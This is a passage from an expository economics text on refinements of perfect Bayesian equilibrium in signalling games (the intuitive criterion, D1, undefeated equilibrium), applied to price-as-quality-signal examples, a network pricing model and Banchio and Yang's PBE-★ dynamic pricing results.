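Under the rule, buyers who saw an advertisement in the first period would be certain of high quality and could not change their minds in the second, so good sellers would advertise only once. But a bad seller could then pay 3 once and gain 2 in both periods, so the two types can no longer separate in this way.

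A defender of the rule would say that the missing second advertisement doesn't matter, because buyers already have proof of high quality and quality hasn't changed. A critic can answer that the first advertisement was proof only if no bad seller ever deviated. A bad seller who ran it anyway would have a good reason to stop, so buyers who see no second advertisement may be right to suspect a bad seller. Nöldeke and van Damme suggest that equilibria that violate the rule may reflect real reputation effects and that economists should not dismiss them.

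Roddie's *Repeated Signalling and Reputation* (2008) builds a theory of reputation on behaviour like this, with types separating again in every period. Starkov finds such beliefs reasonable if the sender's type can change and so needs regular confirmation, but considers them an unreasonable threat otherwise. By that standard, they are more reasonable for a restaurant, which may lose its chef, than for a phone whose design is fixed.

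Signals can still reveal information under the rule. Starkov finds that when periods are very short, the high type can never fully separate, because the low type could copy any convincing action for a moment and enjoy the reputation from then on. But low types may reveal themselves gradually. If half the sellers are bad at the start and a fifth of the remaining bad ones reveal themselves in each period, the probability that a seller still in the pool is good rises from 50% to about 90% after ten periods, without ever reaching 100%. Starkov applies this to Apple, which defended itself against charges of monopoly by pointing out that it had never raised its App Store commission. A long record of low prices can suggest competition, even though a single low price would prove little.

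Signals can also work fully without buyers changing their minds if several buyers compete. *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* (Nöldeke and van Damme, 1990) studies a version of Spence's model in which firms can hire students before they finish their schooling. Able workers produce 2 and the others 1, and one unit of schooling would normally separate them. But enrolling already identifies a student as able, and if firms then immediately offered a wage of 2, less able workers would enrol too.

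In one of their equilibria, firms know that the student is able but still wait until the unit of schooling is complete. If one firm makes an early offer below 2, its rivals immediately offer 2, so the student rejects the early offer and the firm gains nothing. The threat of a bidding war sustains this equilibrium, and firms remain certain of the student's ability throughout. In other equilibria they describe, the freedom to choose off-path beliefs lets firms "threaten credibly by adopting incredible beliefs".

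## Testing the pessimistic belief: the intuitive criterion, D1 and undefeated equilibrium

A seller who asks an unexpected price usually does so deliberately, and one type may have more reason to do so than the other. Most refinements of perfect Bayesian equilibrium use this idea to limit what buyers may believe after a deviation. Three of them lead to conflicting conclusions about pooling prices, both in the one-price example and in Leduc and colleagues' network model.

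### Types with nothing to gain

Cho and Kreps (1987) set out the intuitive criterion in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. Let U_θ be the equilibrium profit of type θ, and let u_θ(x, r) be what that type earns if it announces policy x and the buyer replies with r. Let BR(x, T) be the set of replies to x that are optimal under some belief confined to the types in T. The test has two steps for every unexpected policy x.

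1. Find the types that could do at least as well as in equilibrium if the buyer's belief were as favourable as possible:

   T(x) = { θ : max u_θ(x, r) ≥ U_θ, over all r in BR(x, all types) }

2. Confine the buyer's belief to T(x). The equilibrium fails if some type θ now gains even from the least favourable reply:

   min u_θ(x, r) > U_θ, over all r in BR(x, T(x))

If no type could gain from x, the test places no limit on beliefs there.

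Cho and Kreps explained the idea with an imaginary speech. In Wolitzky's paraphrase, the deviating player tells the other player to believe that the deviation comes from a type that could benefit from it, since no other type would have a reason to deviate.

In their best-known example, a stranger is surly with probability 90% and a wimp otherwise. Surly strangers prefer beer for breakfast and wimps prefer quiche. The stranger gains 1 from eating the preferred breakfast and 2 from avoiding a duel, and an onlooker who sees the breakfast wants to fight only wimps. In one equilibrium everybody eats quiche, because the onlooker would take beer as proof of a wimp and start a duel. But a wimp earns 3 from quiche and could earn at most 2 from beer, while a surly stranger earns 2 from quiche and could earn 3 from beer. The criterion therefore requires the onlooker to attribute beer to a surly stranger,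 and the quiche equilibrium fails. The other pooling equilibrium, where everybody drinks beer, passes.

In the one-price example, the criterion excludes neither type. Suppose both ask 7, so L earns 7 and H earns 5. If a seller asks 9 and convinces the buyer that quality is high, L earns 9 and H earns 7. Both types could gain, so the buyer may still be certain that the seller is L and refuse to buy. The same is true at every other pooling price, so all prices from 4 to 7 pass.

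The criterion has more effect if sellers can do something that costs one type more than the other. Suppose they can offer a warranty that costs L 4 in repairs and H only 1, and that buyers care only about what it reveals. If L asked 9 with a warranty, it would earn at most 9 − 4 = 5, less than the 7 it earns in the pool. H could earn 9 − 2 − 1 = 6, more than the 5 it earns in the pool. A buyer who sees this offer must therefore conclude that the seller is H, so pooling at 7 fails. Kreps and Sobel prove a general result for take-it-or-leave-it offers of this kind. If longer warranties always cost worse types more, two types can make the same offer and have it accepted only if it includes the longest possible warranty.

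Even in Spence's model, the criterion is much weaker with three types of worker. It rules out the least able as the source of a deviation only if the schooling would be unprofitable for them even at the highest wage. But a worker of middling ability who gets that much schooling can count only on a middling wage, which may not justify the deviation.

### The type that gains more easily

Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, introduced a family of stricter tests called divine equilibrium. These tests compare how easily different types gain from a deviation. Economists use the D1 version most.

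For each type θ, let G_θ(x) be the set of replies to x that make θ strictly better off than in equilibrium, and let G⁰_θ(x) be the set that leaves θ exactly as well off. These sets include random replies, as long as they are optimal under some belief. D1 requires the buyer to give θ no weight if some other type θ′ strictly gains whenever θ gains or breaks even:

G_θ(x) ∪ G⁰_θ(x) ⊆ G_θ′(x)

An equilibrium passes if, after every unexpected policy, some reply that is optimal under the remaining beliefs deters every type from choosing that policy. Like the intuitive criterion, the test does not restrict beliefs after a policy if no reply to it would make any type better off.

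In the price example, a reply is a probability q of accepting. If both types ask 7 in equilibrium, L gains from asking x instead when qx > 7, and H gains when q(x − 2) > 5.

| Price asked | L gains if q is above | H gains if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| 9 | 0.778 | 0.714 |
| 9.90 | 0.707 | 0.633 |

H gains at lower probabilities of acceptance than L does because it loses less from a refusal. If the buyer refuses, L gives up 7, but H gives up only 5 because it avoids the production cost of 2. D1 therefore requires the buyer to believe that any seller who asks between 7 and 10 is H. The buyer then accepts 9 for certain, so H earns 7 instead of 5 by deviating, and the pooling equilibrium fails D1. The same comparison rules out every pooling price from 4 to 7.

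The weaker form of divinity leads to a different result. As Wolitzky defines it, the buyer may give the less eager type some weight, but no more than it had under the prior. In the example, she must then assign H a probability of at least one half after a price rise, so she values the unit at 7 or more. Among the prices the buyer always accepts, this form of divinity therefore keeps only 7, as passive beliefs do.

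Divinity thus requires the buyer to consider the type with the lower threshold no less likely than before, while D1 requires the buyer to be certain of that type. D1 requires this certainty even though the gap between the two types' thresholds is small and matters only at a single belief. A buyer who puts more than 5/6 on high quality always accepts a price of 9, so both types gain, and one who puts less on it always refuses, so neither does. The types differ only if the buyer accepts between 71% and 78% of the time, which requires a belief of exactly 5/6.

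*The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) raises the further difficulty that some types might have preferred a different deviation. In the example, an H seller who expects the buyer to reason as D1 requires could ask 9.90, so a buyer who sees 7.50 might wonder why such a seller would ask so little. D1 leaves out alternative deviations because it compares the types at one unexpected price at a time.

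With more than two types, D1 can also be too weak. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who wants to match effort to the firm's quality. In equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would take an offer as a sign of low quality and make little effort. Whenever the low-quality firm would at least break even from hiring, one of the other two would strictly gain. But which one depends on how the worker responds, so D1 does not exclude the low-quality firm. A stricter test, "never a weak best response", does exclude it, and the equilibrium fails.

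### H sells 40% of the time

If D1 rules out every pooling price in the example, a separating equilibrium remains. L asks 4 and always sells. H asks 10, the full value of a good unit, so the buyer is indifferent and accepts with probability 0.4. L would earn 10 × 0.4 = 4 by copying H, the same as it already earns. H earns 8 × 0.4 = 3.20, compared with about 2 from a sure sale just below 4.

This equilibrium passes D1. After a price of 9, L gains if the buyer accepts more than 44.4% of the time, whereas H needs more than 45.7%. L is now the more eager type, so the buyer may attribute the price to L and refuse. If H sold less than 40% of the time, the equilibrium would fail D1, because H would be the more eager type at prices close to 10. The equilibrium would pass the intuitive criterion for any probability of H selling from 25% to 40%.

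Economists widely believed that price could not separate good products from bad in a one-buyer game of this kind, but Ellingsen pointed out that separating equilibria like this one exist and allow some trade in high-quality products. In an earlier version of the paper, from 1995, Ellingsen wrote that this is possible even if buyers have "no private information". A high price can signal quality here because it risks losing the sale, and L loses more than H from a failed sale.

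The signal reduces the gains from trade. Pooling at 7 realises the full average gain of 6, but in the separating equilibrium good units go unsold 60% of the time and the average gain falls to 3.60. The buyer gets nothing in either case, so the sellers bear the whole loss. L earns 4 instead of 7, and H earns 3.20 instead of 5.

The loss also does not shrink as bad units become rare. If 99 units in 100 were good, both types could sell at 9.94, and H would earn 7.94. D1 would still reject that pool and leave H with 3.20. If there were no bad units, H could sell every unit at 10 and earn 8. Kreps and Sobel consider this perhaps the least appealing feature of such tests. In their used-car example, owners of good cars must offer long warranties even if only one car in a hundred is a lemon.

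### Stiglitz's objection

Joseph Stiglitz objected that these tests revise what buyers infer from a deviation but not what they infer from the expected action. If good sellers have a reason to deviate, buyers should also draw a conclusion when a seller does not.

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, works through the objection in Spence's model, where able workers produce 2 and the others 1, and a unit of schooling costs them 0.5 and 1 respectively. If one worker in ten is less able and nobody goes to school, employers pay everyone 1.90. A less able worker who got 0.15 units of schooling would net at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so could not gain, but an able worker could net 2 − 0.075 = 1.925. The intuitive criterion therefore requires employers to treat this much schooling as proof of ability, and it rejects the pool. In the only equilibrium left, able workers get a full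 unit of schooling and net 1.50, while the others get none and earn 1, so everybody is worse off than in the pool.

Stiglitz's reasoning takes the argument further:

1. If able workers all get 0.15 units, employers conclude that anyone without schooling is less able, and pay 1.
2. Less able workers can no longer count on 1.90, so they get 0.15 units too, since even 1.85 is better than 1.
3. Employers who foresee this pay only 1.90 to workers with 0.15 units.
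4. An able worker then earns 1.825 with schooling, less than the 1.90 available in the original pool, and has no reason to deviate.

The same objection applies to D1 in the price example. If H leaves the pool at 7 to ask 9, a buyer who sees 7 should conclude that the seller is L and pay no more than 4. L will then want to ask 9 too, since a guaranteed sale at 9 is much better than one at 4. But if both types ask 9, the unit is worth only 7 on average and the buyer refuses.

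Cho and Kreps reported Stiglitz's objection and admitted that their criterion "is not completely intuitive". In a 2023 textbook that Zeng quotes, Kreps wrote that what counts as intuitive "is largely subjective".

A defender of the tests can reply that they concern a single, unexpected deviation from an established practice. One seller who asks 9 doesn't change what buyers think of the many who ask 7, so L can still count on 7 when deciding whether to ask 9 too. Kreps and Sobel describe this view, in which equilibrium profits are a status quo that players already "have", but they note that players cannot take those profits for granted if the equilibrium is suspect.

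The intuitive criterion also has a formal defence in Kohlberg and Mertens's theory of strategic stability. Roughly, an outcome is stable if it survives every kind of small mistake that players might make, not just one kind that the modeller picks. In finite signalling games, for almost all payoffs, the outcome of an equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion is not stable. Banks and Sobel use a similar link to prove that divine equilibria exist, and Cho and Sobel (1990) rely on it when they identify a class of signalling games in which restrictions like these leave a unique outcome. Prices can take infinitely many values, however, and Kreps and Sobel say that the result for finite games supports the criterion in such cases only "in spirit".

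Wolitzky lists three other ways to select an equilibrium that avoid Stiglitz's objection. One is to assume that receivers observe signals with some noise, so that no observation is ever off path. Another is to assume that observing the signal is costly. In the breakfast game, an onlooker will not incur that cost to detect beer if nobody ever orders it. Surly strangers can then drink beer without risk, so the quiche equilibrium fails without any assumption about what the onlooker would infer from beer. This argument is harder to apply to prices, since buyers can hardly avoid seeing the price of what they buy.

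The third approach derives beliefs from learning, in which senders try every action and receivers see what follows. Clark and Fudenberg (2021), in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, obtain a refinement this way, and every equilibrium that satisfies it also passes the intuitive criterion. Learning may therefore support the criterion even if the speech that first motivated it is unsound.

### Undefeated equilibrium

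Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, accepted the objection and proposed a different test, which compares whole equilibria. The buyer's beliefs after the expected price and after the deviation therefore always come from the same equilibrium.

An equilibrium E′ defeats another equilibrium E if there is a policy x such that

- no type uses x in E, but some set K of types uses it in E′;
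- every type in K earns at least as much in E′ as in E;
- at least one type in K earns strictly more.

An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it. Under this refinement, a buyer who sees x should read it as an attempt by the types in K to move to the equilibrium they prefer.

In the price example, pooling at 7 defeats pooling at any lower price. If both types are expected to ask 6 and a seller asks 7 instead, the buyer can interpret this as a move to an equilibrium in which both types ask 7 and earn more, so she keeps her prior belief and accepts. Pooling at 7 also defeats the equilibrium that D1 selects, because L earns 7 instead of 4 and H earns 5 instead of 3.20. No equilibrium gives either type more than it earns from pooling at 7, so no equilibrium defeats it.

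| Equilibrium | L's profit | H's profit | Intuitive criterion | D1 | Undefeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask 4 | 4 | 2 | Passes | Fails | No |
| Both ask 7 | 7 | 5 | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| L asks 4, H asks 10 and sells 40% of the time | 4 | 3.20 | Passes | Passes | No |

Unlike D1, this test depends on the prior. If a fraction p of units is good, H earns 2 + 6p at the highest pooling price. H earns 3.20 by asking 10 and selling 40% of the time, so pooling at that price is better for H when p is above 0.2 and worse when p is below 0.2. When p is below 0.2, the separating equilibrium defeats every pool. L's preference for the pool doesn't matter because only H asks 10.

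The test can protect doubtful equilibria because it gives a veto to every type that would use the new policy. In the breakfast game, both types drink beer in the better-known equilibrium, but the wimp prefers the equilibrium in which both eat quiche. The quiche equilibrium is therefore undefeated, even though the onlooker's belief about beer is the kind that Cho and Kreps wanted to exclude.

One equilibrium also cannot defeat another through a policy that the other already uses. In an example that Zeng takes from Cho and Sobel, workers choose between no schooling and one unit. If only able workers go to school, they earn 3/4 after its cost and the others earn 2/3. If nobody goes to school, everyone earns 5/6. Both types prefer the second equilibrium, but it doesn't defeat the first, because the less able already choose no schooling in the first.

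In some games, every equilibrium is defeated. Mailath and colleagues describe a game with three types in which each pair of types has a message it can share. In each equilibrium where a pair shares its message, one of the two would do better by sharing a different message with the third type, who would also gain. The three equilibria defeat one another in a cycle, and each also defeats the equilibrium where no type sends any of these messages.

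### The tests on a network

Leduc and colleagues do not apply these tests to their model, so the calculations that follow are not theirs. D1 compares the replies of one receiver, but their model has many consumers. To extend D1 to this case, assume that after any given policy both types would face the same share a of consumers who buy early. The replies to compare are then all the shares that some common belief could produce in a mean-field equilibrium. As before, every consumer has one neighbour, and early use is worth 6 at the prior.

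The intuitive criterion removes one of the stranger equilibria. At (12, 20, 75), H earns 0.80 and L earns 9.60. L could earn at most 9 by deviating to (9, 19.90, 0), even if everybody bought early, so consumers who see this deviation must conclude that the seller is H. They all buy early, since a good product is worth 30 to them over the two periods, and H earns 9, so the pool fails. The same argument rules out any pool in which L earns more than H, using a deviation with a first price between their two profits.

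The pool that Leduc and colleagues study, with 65% of consumers buying early at (6, 20, 0), passes the intuitive criterion. To break the pool, H would need a policy that earns it more than 8.45 when consumers are sure of high quality, and from which L could never earn more than 3.90. But consumers who are sure of high quality will normally all buy early or all buy late, and L then earns as much as H from the same policy. A referral fee can split them between the two periods only if the first price exceeds the second by at least 10, and at such prices L would also earn well over 3.90.

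D1 is harder to satisfy. After a deviation to (9, 19.90, 0), H earns 9a + 19.9a(1 − a) and L earns 9a. Any value of a from 0 to 1 is possible, depending on whether consumers put the chance of high quality nearer to 47.5% or 47.6%. The thresholds depend on what the types earn in the pool, which in turn depends on how many consumers buy early there:

| Share buying early in the pool | H's profit | L's profit | H gains from deviating if a is above | L gains if a is above |
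|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.00 | 3.00 | 0.372 | 0.333 |
| 65% | 8.45 | 3.90 | 0.406 | 0.433 |
| 87.5% | 7.44 | 5.25 | 0.334 | 0.583 |

When 65% of consumers buy early in the pool, H gains whenever L does, and also for shares between 0.406 and 0.433. D1 therefore requires consumers to believe that the seller is H. They then all buy at 9, so H earns more than 8.45 and the pool fails. Offers of this kind break the pool at (6, 20, 0) whenever more than about 58% of consumers buy early.

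The pool with 50% passes D1 against every deviation. With one neighbour each, H's profit from any policy exceeds L's by

(P₁ − η)·a(1 − a)

which is never more than 20 × ¼ = 5, because nobody pays more than 20 in the second period. In this pool, H already earns exactly 5 more than L. Any response that gives H more than 8 must therefore give L more than 3, so consumers may always blame L.

D1 thus rejects the pool in which 65% of consumers buy early and keeps one in which both types earn less. In the pool it keeps, only half of consumers buy early, and L earns so little that it would readily deviate. This makes the pessimistic belief that a deviator is L look reasonable.

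The undefeated test reverses this choice. In the pool at (5.974, 19.90, 0), about 65% of consumers buy early, H earns 8.41 and L earns 3.88. Both types prefer this pool to the one in which 50% buy early, so it defeats that pool. No other pool gives H as much as 8.45, and neither type earns a positive profit in a separating equilibrium, so the 65% pool is undefeated.

The pool with 87.5% is also undefeated. It gives the seller the highest possible expected profit before learning the quality, and a pool that made both types better off would have to raise that profit. H prefers 65% and L prefers 87.5%, so moving from either pool to the other would make one type worse off. The pools with shares in between are also undefeated. The pool at (12, 20, 75) is defeated because both types would earn slightly more at (11, 20, 100).

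Zeng proposes a test that can override such a veto. One equilibrium is more "persuasive" than another if the types that prefer it would move first and the rest would then want to follow. This resembles the earlier argument for the pool that H likes best, which L has to join because L earns nothing once consumers recognise its type. In Spence's model, the test selects only the outcome that is best for the most able workers.

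On the network, however, the argument also works in the other direction. If L moves first to the pool with 87.5%, consumers will recognise a seller who stays behind as H, and they will all buy early at about 6. H would then earn about 6, compared with 7.44 in L's pool, so it would follow L. H loses its late sales at 20 when consumers know its quality is high, so Zeng's test cannot be used to select one pool over the other.

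All three tests reject (12, 20, 75), and D1 also rejects the pool that Leduc and colleagues go on to study. Their remark that no reasonable refinement selects among the pools is therefore too strong if it means that the tests treat all pools alike. But none of the tests singles out the pool with 65%, so the case for that pool still depends on the assumption that H chooses the policy and L has to copy it.

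## PBE-★: when the seller holds the off-path belief

Buyers have private information too, and a seller can infer some of it from their past purchases. In *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, Banchio and Yang (2021) study a seller who sets a second price after seeing whether the buyer accepted the first, so the buyer's decision serves as the signal. Their PBE-★ restricts off-path beliefs, which Leduc and colleagues' similarly named PBE* leaves free. The paper first circulated as *Static Pricing*, and Yang still lists the December 2021 version as a working paper.

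### The ratchet effect

Suppose a buyer wants one loaf of bread a day and values it at either 2 or 1, the same every day. If only a high-value buyer would accept today's price, accepting reveals her value, and the seller will charge her 2 from tomorrow. If she refuses, the seller will take her for a low-value buyer and charge 1. Over two days, refusing gains a high-value buyer 1 tomorrow, so she accepts today only if the price is at most 1, which gains her at least as much. Over three days, refusing gains her 2, so she would accept only a free loaf.

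Economists call this the ratchet effect. As Dilmé (2025) explains in *Repeated trade with imperfect information about previous transactions*, the high-value buyer gives up a small surplus now to get better prices later. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) describe the same problem in the workplace, where able workers hide their ability if they expect that a manager who discovers it will give them more work or less pay.

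The effect can cost a seller nearly all the revenue that commitment would earn. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) consider a buyer who values each day's item the same, at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A seller who could commit to all future prices would charge ½ every day and earn an expected total of 50 over 200 days. Hart and Tirole, and then Schmidt, had shown that without commitment, total revenue stays below a fixed amount however many days there are. A seller whose only commitment is not to raise the price after a purchase earns about 10 over the 200 days.

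The ratchet effect is weaker if values change, because today's purchase then reveals less about tomorrow's value. Kennan's *Repeated Bargaining with Persistent Private Information* studies negotiations, such as those between a union and an employer, in which private information lasts for some time but not forever. Sellers learn in that model. Banchio and Yang ask whether such learning is profitable for a seller who cannot commit to future prices.

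### What the seller would like to promise

Their main model has two periods and a product that costs nothing to make.

1. The buyer learns v₁, her value for a unit in the first period.
2. The seller asks a price P₁, and the buyer accepts or refuses.
3. The buyer learns v₂, her value for a unit in the second period.
4. The seller asks P_A if she accepted the first offer and P_R if she refused it.
5. The buyer accepts or refuses, and the game ends.

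The seller knows how values are distributed but never sees them. In the second period the buyer has no reason to hide her value, so she buys if v₂ is at least the price.

In Banchio and Yang's first example, v₁ and v₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. A price x in this range sells with probability 2 − x and earns x(2 − x) on average. Average revenue is highest at x = 1, so posting 1 for both periods earns 2 in total.

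The seller could earn more by committing to charge 1.50 at first, then 1 after a purchase and 2 after a refusal. A buyer who refuses the first offer gets nothing, because v₂ is never above 2. A buyer who accepts pays 1.50 now and expects a surplus of 0.50 later, since v₂ averages 1.50 and the second price is 1. Her total is

v₁ − 1.50 + 0.50 = v₁ − 1

which is never negative. Every buyer therefore buys in both periods, and the seller earns 2.50. The first price includes 1 for the first unit and 0.50 for the right to buy the second at 1. Because the buyer pays that 0.50 before learning v₂, the seller captures all the surplus expected from the second unit. Banchio and Yang show that no other selling scheme could earn more than 2.50 here.

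A seller who has not committed would not charge 2 after a refusal, because a price of 1 is sure to sell and a price of 2 almost never does. Buyers foresee this and expect to pay 1 in the second period whatever they do in the first. Only those with v₁ of at least 1.50 accept the first offer, so the seller earns 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. The seller would earn more by charging 1 in both periods.

### How a belief can replace the promise

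In the second example, the only change is that if v₁ is exactly 2, then v₂ is also 2. A buyer with v₁ = 2 has probability zero, so demand is unchanged.

Suppose again that the seller expects every buyer to accept 1.50. A refusal is then off path, and the seller can believe that it came from the buyer with v₁ = 2. That buyer will pay 2 in the second period, so 2 is now the seller's best price after a refusal. Buyers who expect this price all accept the first offer, including the one with v₁ = 2, who gets a total payoff of 1.50 by accepting and nothing by refusing. This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the seller earns 2.50 without promising anything.

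The special buyer makes the belief possible. In the first example, a buyer who refuses does not yet know v₂, so the seller learns nothing about v₂ from the refusal if she accepts that players cannot signal what they do not know. Weak PBE would allow the belief even there. The special buyer need not have probability zero. If one buyer in a hundred had both values equal to 2, the seller would still earn about 2.50 from the same construction.

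This belief works like the zero belief in reverse. A buyer wants the seller to think her value is low, so the worst belief for a deviating buyer is that her value is high. But here the seller both holds the belief and profits from it. By choosing this belief, the modeller gives the seller the benefit of a commitment that the model was meant to exclude.

### The definition of PBE-★

A PBE-★ is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that meets two further conditions:

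- after an unexpected refusal, the seller is certain that the buyer has the lowest current value not yet ruled out;
- after an unexpected purchase, the seller is certain that the buyer has the highest current value not yet ruled out.

| | PBE* | PBE-★ |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Leduc and colleagues | Banchio and Yang |
| Who has private information | The seller, about quality | The buyer, about her own value |
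| What the other side interprets | A pricing policy | A purchase or a refusal |
| Off-path beliefs | Any belief that all consumers share | Set by the definition |
| Other change to PBE | Consumers play a mean-field equilibrium | None |

In the second example, a seller who follows the PBE-★ rule attributes a refusal to the buyer with v₁ = 1. That buyer's second value is evenly spread between 1 and 2, so the seller then asks a price of 1. Refusing the first offer is now worth 0.50 to almost every buyer. A buyer with v₁ of 1.20 would get 0.20 by accepting, so she refuses, and so does every other buyer with v₁ below 1.50. The outcome that earned the seller 2.50 is no longer an equilibrium, and the seller can earn at most 2.

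Only the condition on refusals limits what the seller can achieve. If everyone is expected to refuse, attributing a purchase to the highest type leads to the highest second price, which deters buying most. The worst-belief argument from the one-price example therefore applies, and the condition on purchases rules out no outcomes. After an unexpected refusal, however, PBE-★ requires the belief most favourable to the buyer who deviated.

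The rule resembles Starkov's, under which a surprise makes the receiver certain of the lowest remaining type. But a buyer's value can change between periods, so a seller who is certain about v₁ may still have more to learn about v₂.

### D1 when the game continues

Banchio and Yang derive these beliefs from D1, which rules out a type if another type gains from a deviation under more of the possible replies. In an ordinary signalling game, the reply ends the game. Here the seller replies to a refusal with a plan for all future prices, and the buyer then makes further choices, so Banchio and Yang adapt the test to this setting.

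1. For each type of buyer, compare the equilibrium payoff with what she would get by deviating and then responding as well as possible to a given plan.
2. Remove a type if some other type strictly gains under every plan that makes the first type gain or break even. Repeat until no more types can be removed.
3. Reject the equilibrium if a remaining type would gain even under the least favourable plan that the seller could follow in an equilibrium of the remaining game. In that equilibrium the seller believes only in the remaining types, and it must itself pass the test.

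The last step of the test refers to the same test in a shorter game, so the modeller applies the test backwards from the end of the game. Banchio and Yang use the name PBE-D for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that passes it.

The calculation below applies the comparison in step 2 to the second example, where every buyer is meant to accept 1.50. A buyer would rather refuse if the second price is below the value in the last column.

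| First value, v₁ | Payoff from accepting | Refusing is better if the second price is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The buyer with v₁ = 1 gains from refusing at the widest range of prices, so D1 attributes the refusal to her. Raising v₁ by 1 makes accepting today worth 1 more, but it raises the expected gain from a better price tomorrow by less than 1. Any plan that makes refusing worthwhile for a high-value buyer therefore makes it even more worthwhile for a lower-value one. By the same reasoning, D1 attributes an unexpected purchase to the highest type.

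D1 is controversial, but in this example the intuitive criterion is enough to reject the commitment outcome. Whatever the seller believes about the buyer, the seller won't ask less than 1 in the second period, since even the lowest type will pay that. The buyer with v₁ = 2 could therefore get at most 1 by refusing, compared with 1.50 by accepting, so the criterion excludes her. Only types with v₁ of 1.50 or less remain. Their second values are evenly spread, so the seller asks 1 and the threat fails.

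Under the assumptions of their main theorem, Banchio and Yang prove two results that link the concepts:

- every PBE-★ is a PBE-D;
- for every PBE-D there is a PBE-★ with the same sales and the same total discounted payments, except possibly in cases of probability zero.

The proof of the second result starts with a PBE-D in which the seller may hold some other belief after an unexpected refusal. It replaces that belief with certainty that the buyer is the lowest type, and replaces the seller's plan with the one that is worst for that type among those allowed in step 3. Because the equilibrium passed D1, this plan still deters the lowest type from refusing, and therefore also deters the higher types, who have less to gain. Economists can therefore use the simple beliefs of PBE-★ without losing any outcome that D1 allows.

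### The main theorem

Let F₁(v₁) be the share of buyers whose first value is at most v₁, and f₁ its density. Let f₂(v₂ | v₁) be the density of the second value for a buyer whose first value is v₁. Let δ ≤ 1 be the weight both sides give to second-period payoffs. The theorem needs three assumptions.

1. **Persistence.** A higher first value makes high second values relatively more likely. If v₁′ is greater than v₁, the ratio f₂(v₂ | v₁′) / f₂(v₂ | v₁) rises with v₂.
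2. **Limited carry-over.** A difference in first values leads to a limited difference in expected second values:

   E[v₂ | v₁′] − E[v₂ | v₁] < (v₁′ − v₁)/δ

3. **Regularity.** The expression

   ψ(v₁, v₂) = v₂ − I(v₁, v₂)·[1 − F₁(v₁)]/f₁(v₁)

   never falls as v₁ or v₂ rises. Here I(v₁, v₂) measures how much a small increase in v₁ raises v₂.

If v₂ equals c·v₁ plus normally distributed noise, the first two assumptions mean that c lies between 0 and 1/δ. Then I equals c, and the third assumption holds for many common distributions of v₁, including the uniform.

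**Theorem.** Under these assumptions a PBE-D exists, and in every PBE-D the seller's revenue is at most

π₁* + δπ₂*

where π₁* and π₂* are the most that a single posted price could earn in each period. Learning about the buyer therefore never earns the seller more than posting both prices in advance. The two examples fall just outside the assumptions, because v₁ says nothing about v₂ for almost any buyer, but the direct calculation gave the same limit of 2.

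Banchio and Yang prove the limit on revenue in three steps.

**Step 1. The price after a purchase is at least as high as the price after a refusal.** The second assumption implies that buyers accept the first offer exactly when v₁ is at least some cutoff k. A purchase therefore signals a higher v₁, and by the first assumption a higher v₂ too, so the seller sets P_A ≥ P_R. If everyone accepts or everyone refuses, one of the two responses is off path, and the beliefs in PBE-★ ensure that P_A ≥ P_R still holds.

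**Step 2: let the seller commit, but only to prices in that order.** A seller who could commit to any P₁, P_A and P_R with P_A ≥ P_R could copy every equilibrium, so its best revenue is an upper limit for all of them. Using a result from the theory of dynamic mechanism design, Banchio and Yang show that this revenue is at most the expected value of

- v₁ − [1 − F₁(v₁)]/f₁(v₁), if the buyer buys in the first period,
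- plus δψ(v₁, v₂), if she buys in the second,

minus δ times the surplus that a buyer with the lowest v₁ could expect from refusing the first offer and waiting for P_R. The amounts subtracted from v₁ and v₂ reflect the surplus that the seller must leave to buyers with higher first values to stop them from imitating lower ones.

**Step 3 shows that the two second-period prices should be equal.** The seller wants to make a second sale only when ψ is positive. Suppose v₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half of it carries over, so that ψ = v₂ − (1 − v₁)/2. The seller then wants to sell to a buyer with v₁ = 0.20 only if v₂ is above 0.40, but to a buyer with v₁ = 0.80 whenever v₂ is above 0.10. It would therefore like to charge less after a purchase, which step 1 rules out.

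Let z be the value of v₂ at which ψ is zero for the buyer at the cutoff k. If P_R is below z and P_A is above it, moving both prices to z helps the seller. Lowering P_A adds only sales with positive ψ, and raising P_R removes only sales with negative ψ. The higher P_R also leaves less surplus to the lowest type. If both prices are on the same side of z, the seller does at least as well by setting the price further from z equal to the other. The best prices are therefore equal, and two prices posted in advance achieve the same revenue.

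The proof uses the restriction on off-path beliefs only in step 1, so it doesn't need the full strength of D1. Banchio and Yang note that any refinement would suffice if it made an unexpected refusal lower the seller's estimate of v₂ and an unexpected purchase raise it. Passive beliefs would also work, as long as the seller has a single best price under the prior, because P_A and P_R would then be equal. The seller can beat posted prices only by treating a refusal as a sign of a higher value.

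The theorem sets a maximum but doesn't guarantee that the seller can reach it. Posting prices in advance requires commitment, and without it the seller in Devanur and colleagues' model earns far less than posted-price revenue. With posted prices, the seller only has to keep to a fixed price, whereas the more profitable scheme requires it to give discounts to the customers who have shown that they will pay most. Loyalty programmes make this kind of promise. Banchio and Yang point out that firms often try to change or cancel these programmes, and that AutoZone, Staples and AT&T have all faced class actions over theirs.

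The limit also holds if owning the first unit makes the second more valuable, because a purchase is then an even stronger sign of a high v₂. For more than two periods, Banchio and Yang let the seller commit at any date to fixed prices for all the remaining units. Under a stronger assumption about how values change, every PBE-D has the same outcome as committing at the start to the best single price for each period.

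### When a purchase signals a lower value later

The result can fail if buyers who want the first unit tend to value the second one less. The seller then wants to lower its price after a purchase, so it doesn't need to promise a lower price.

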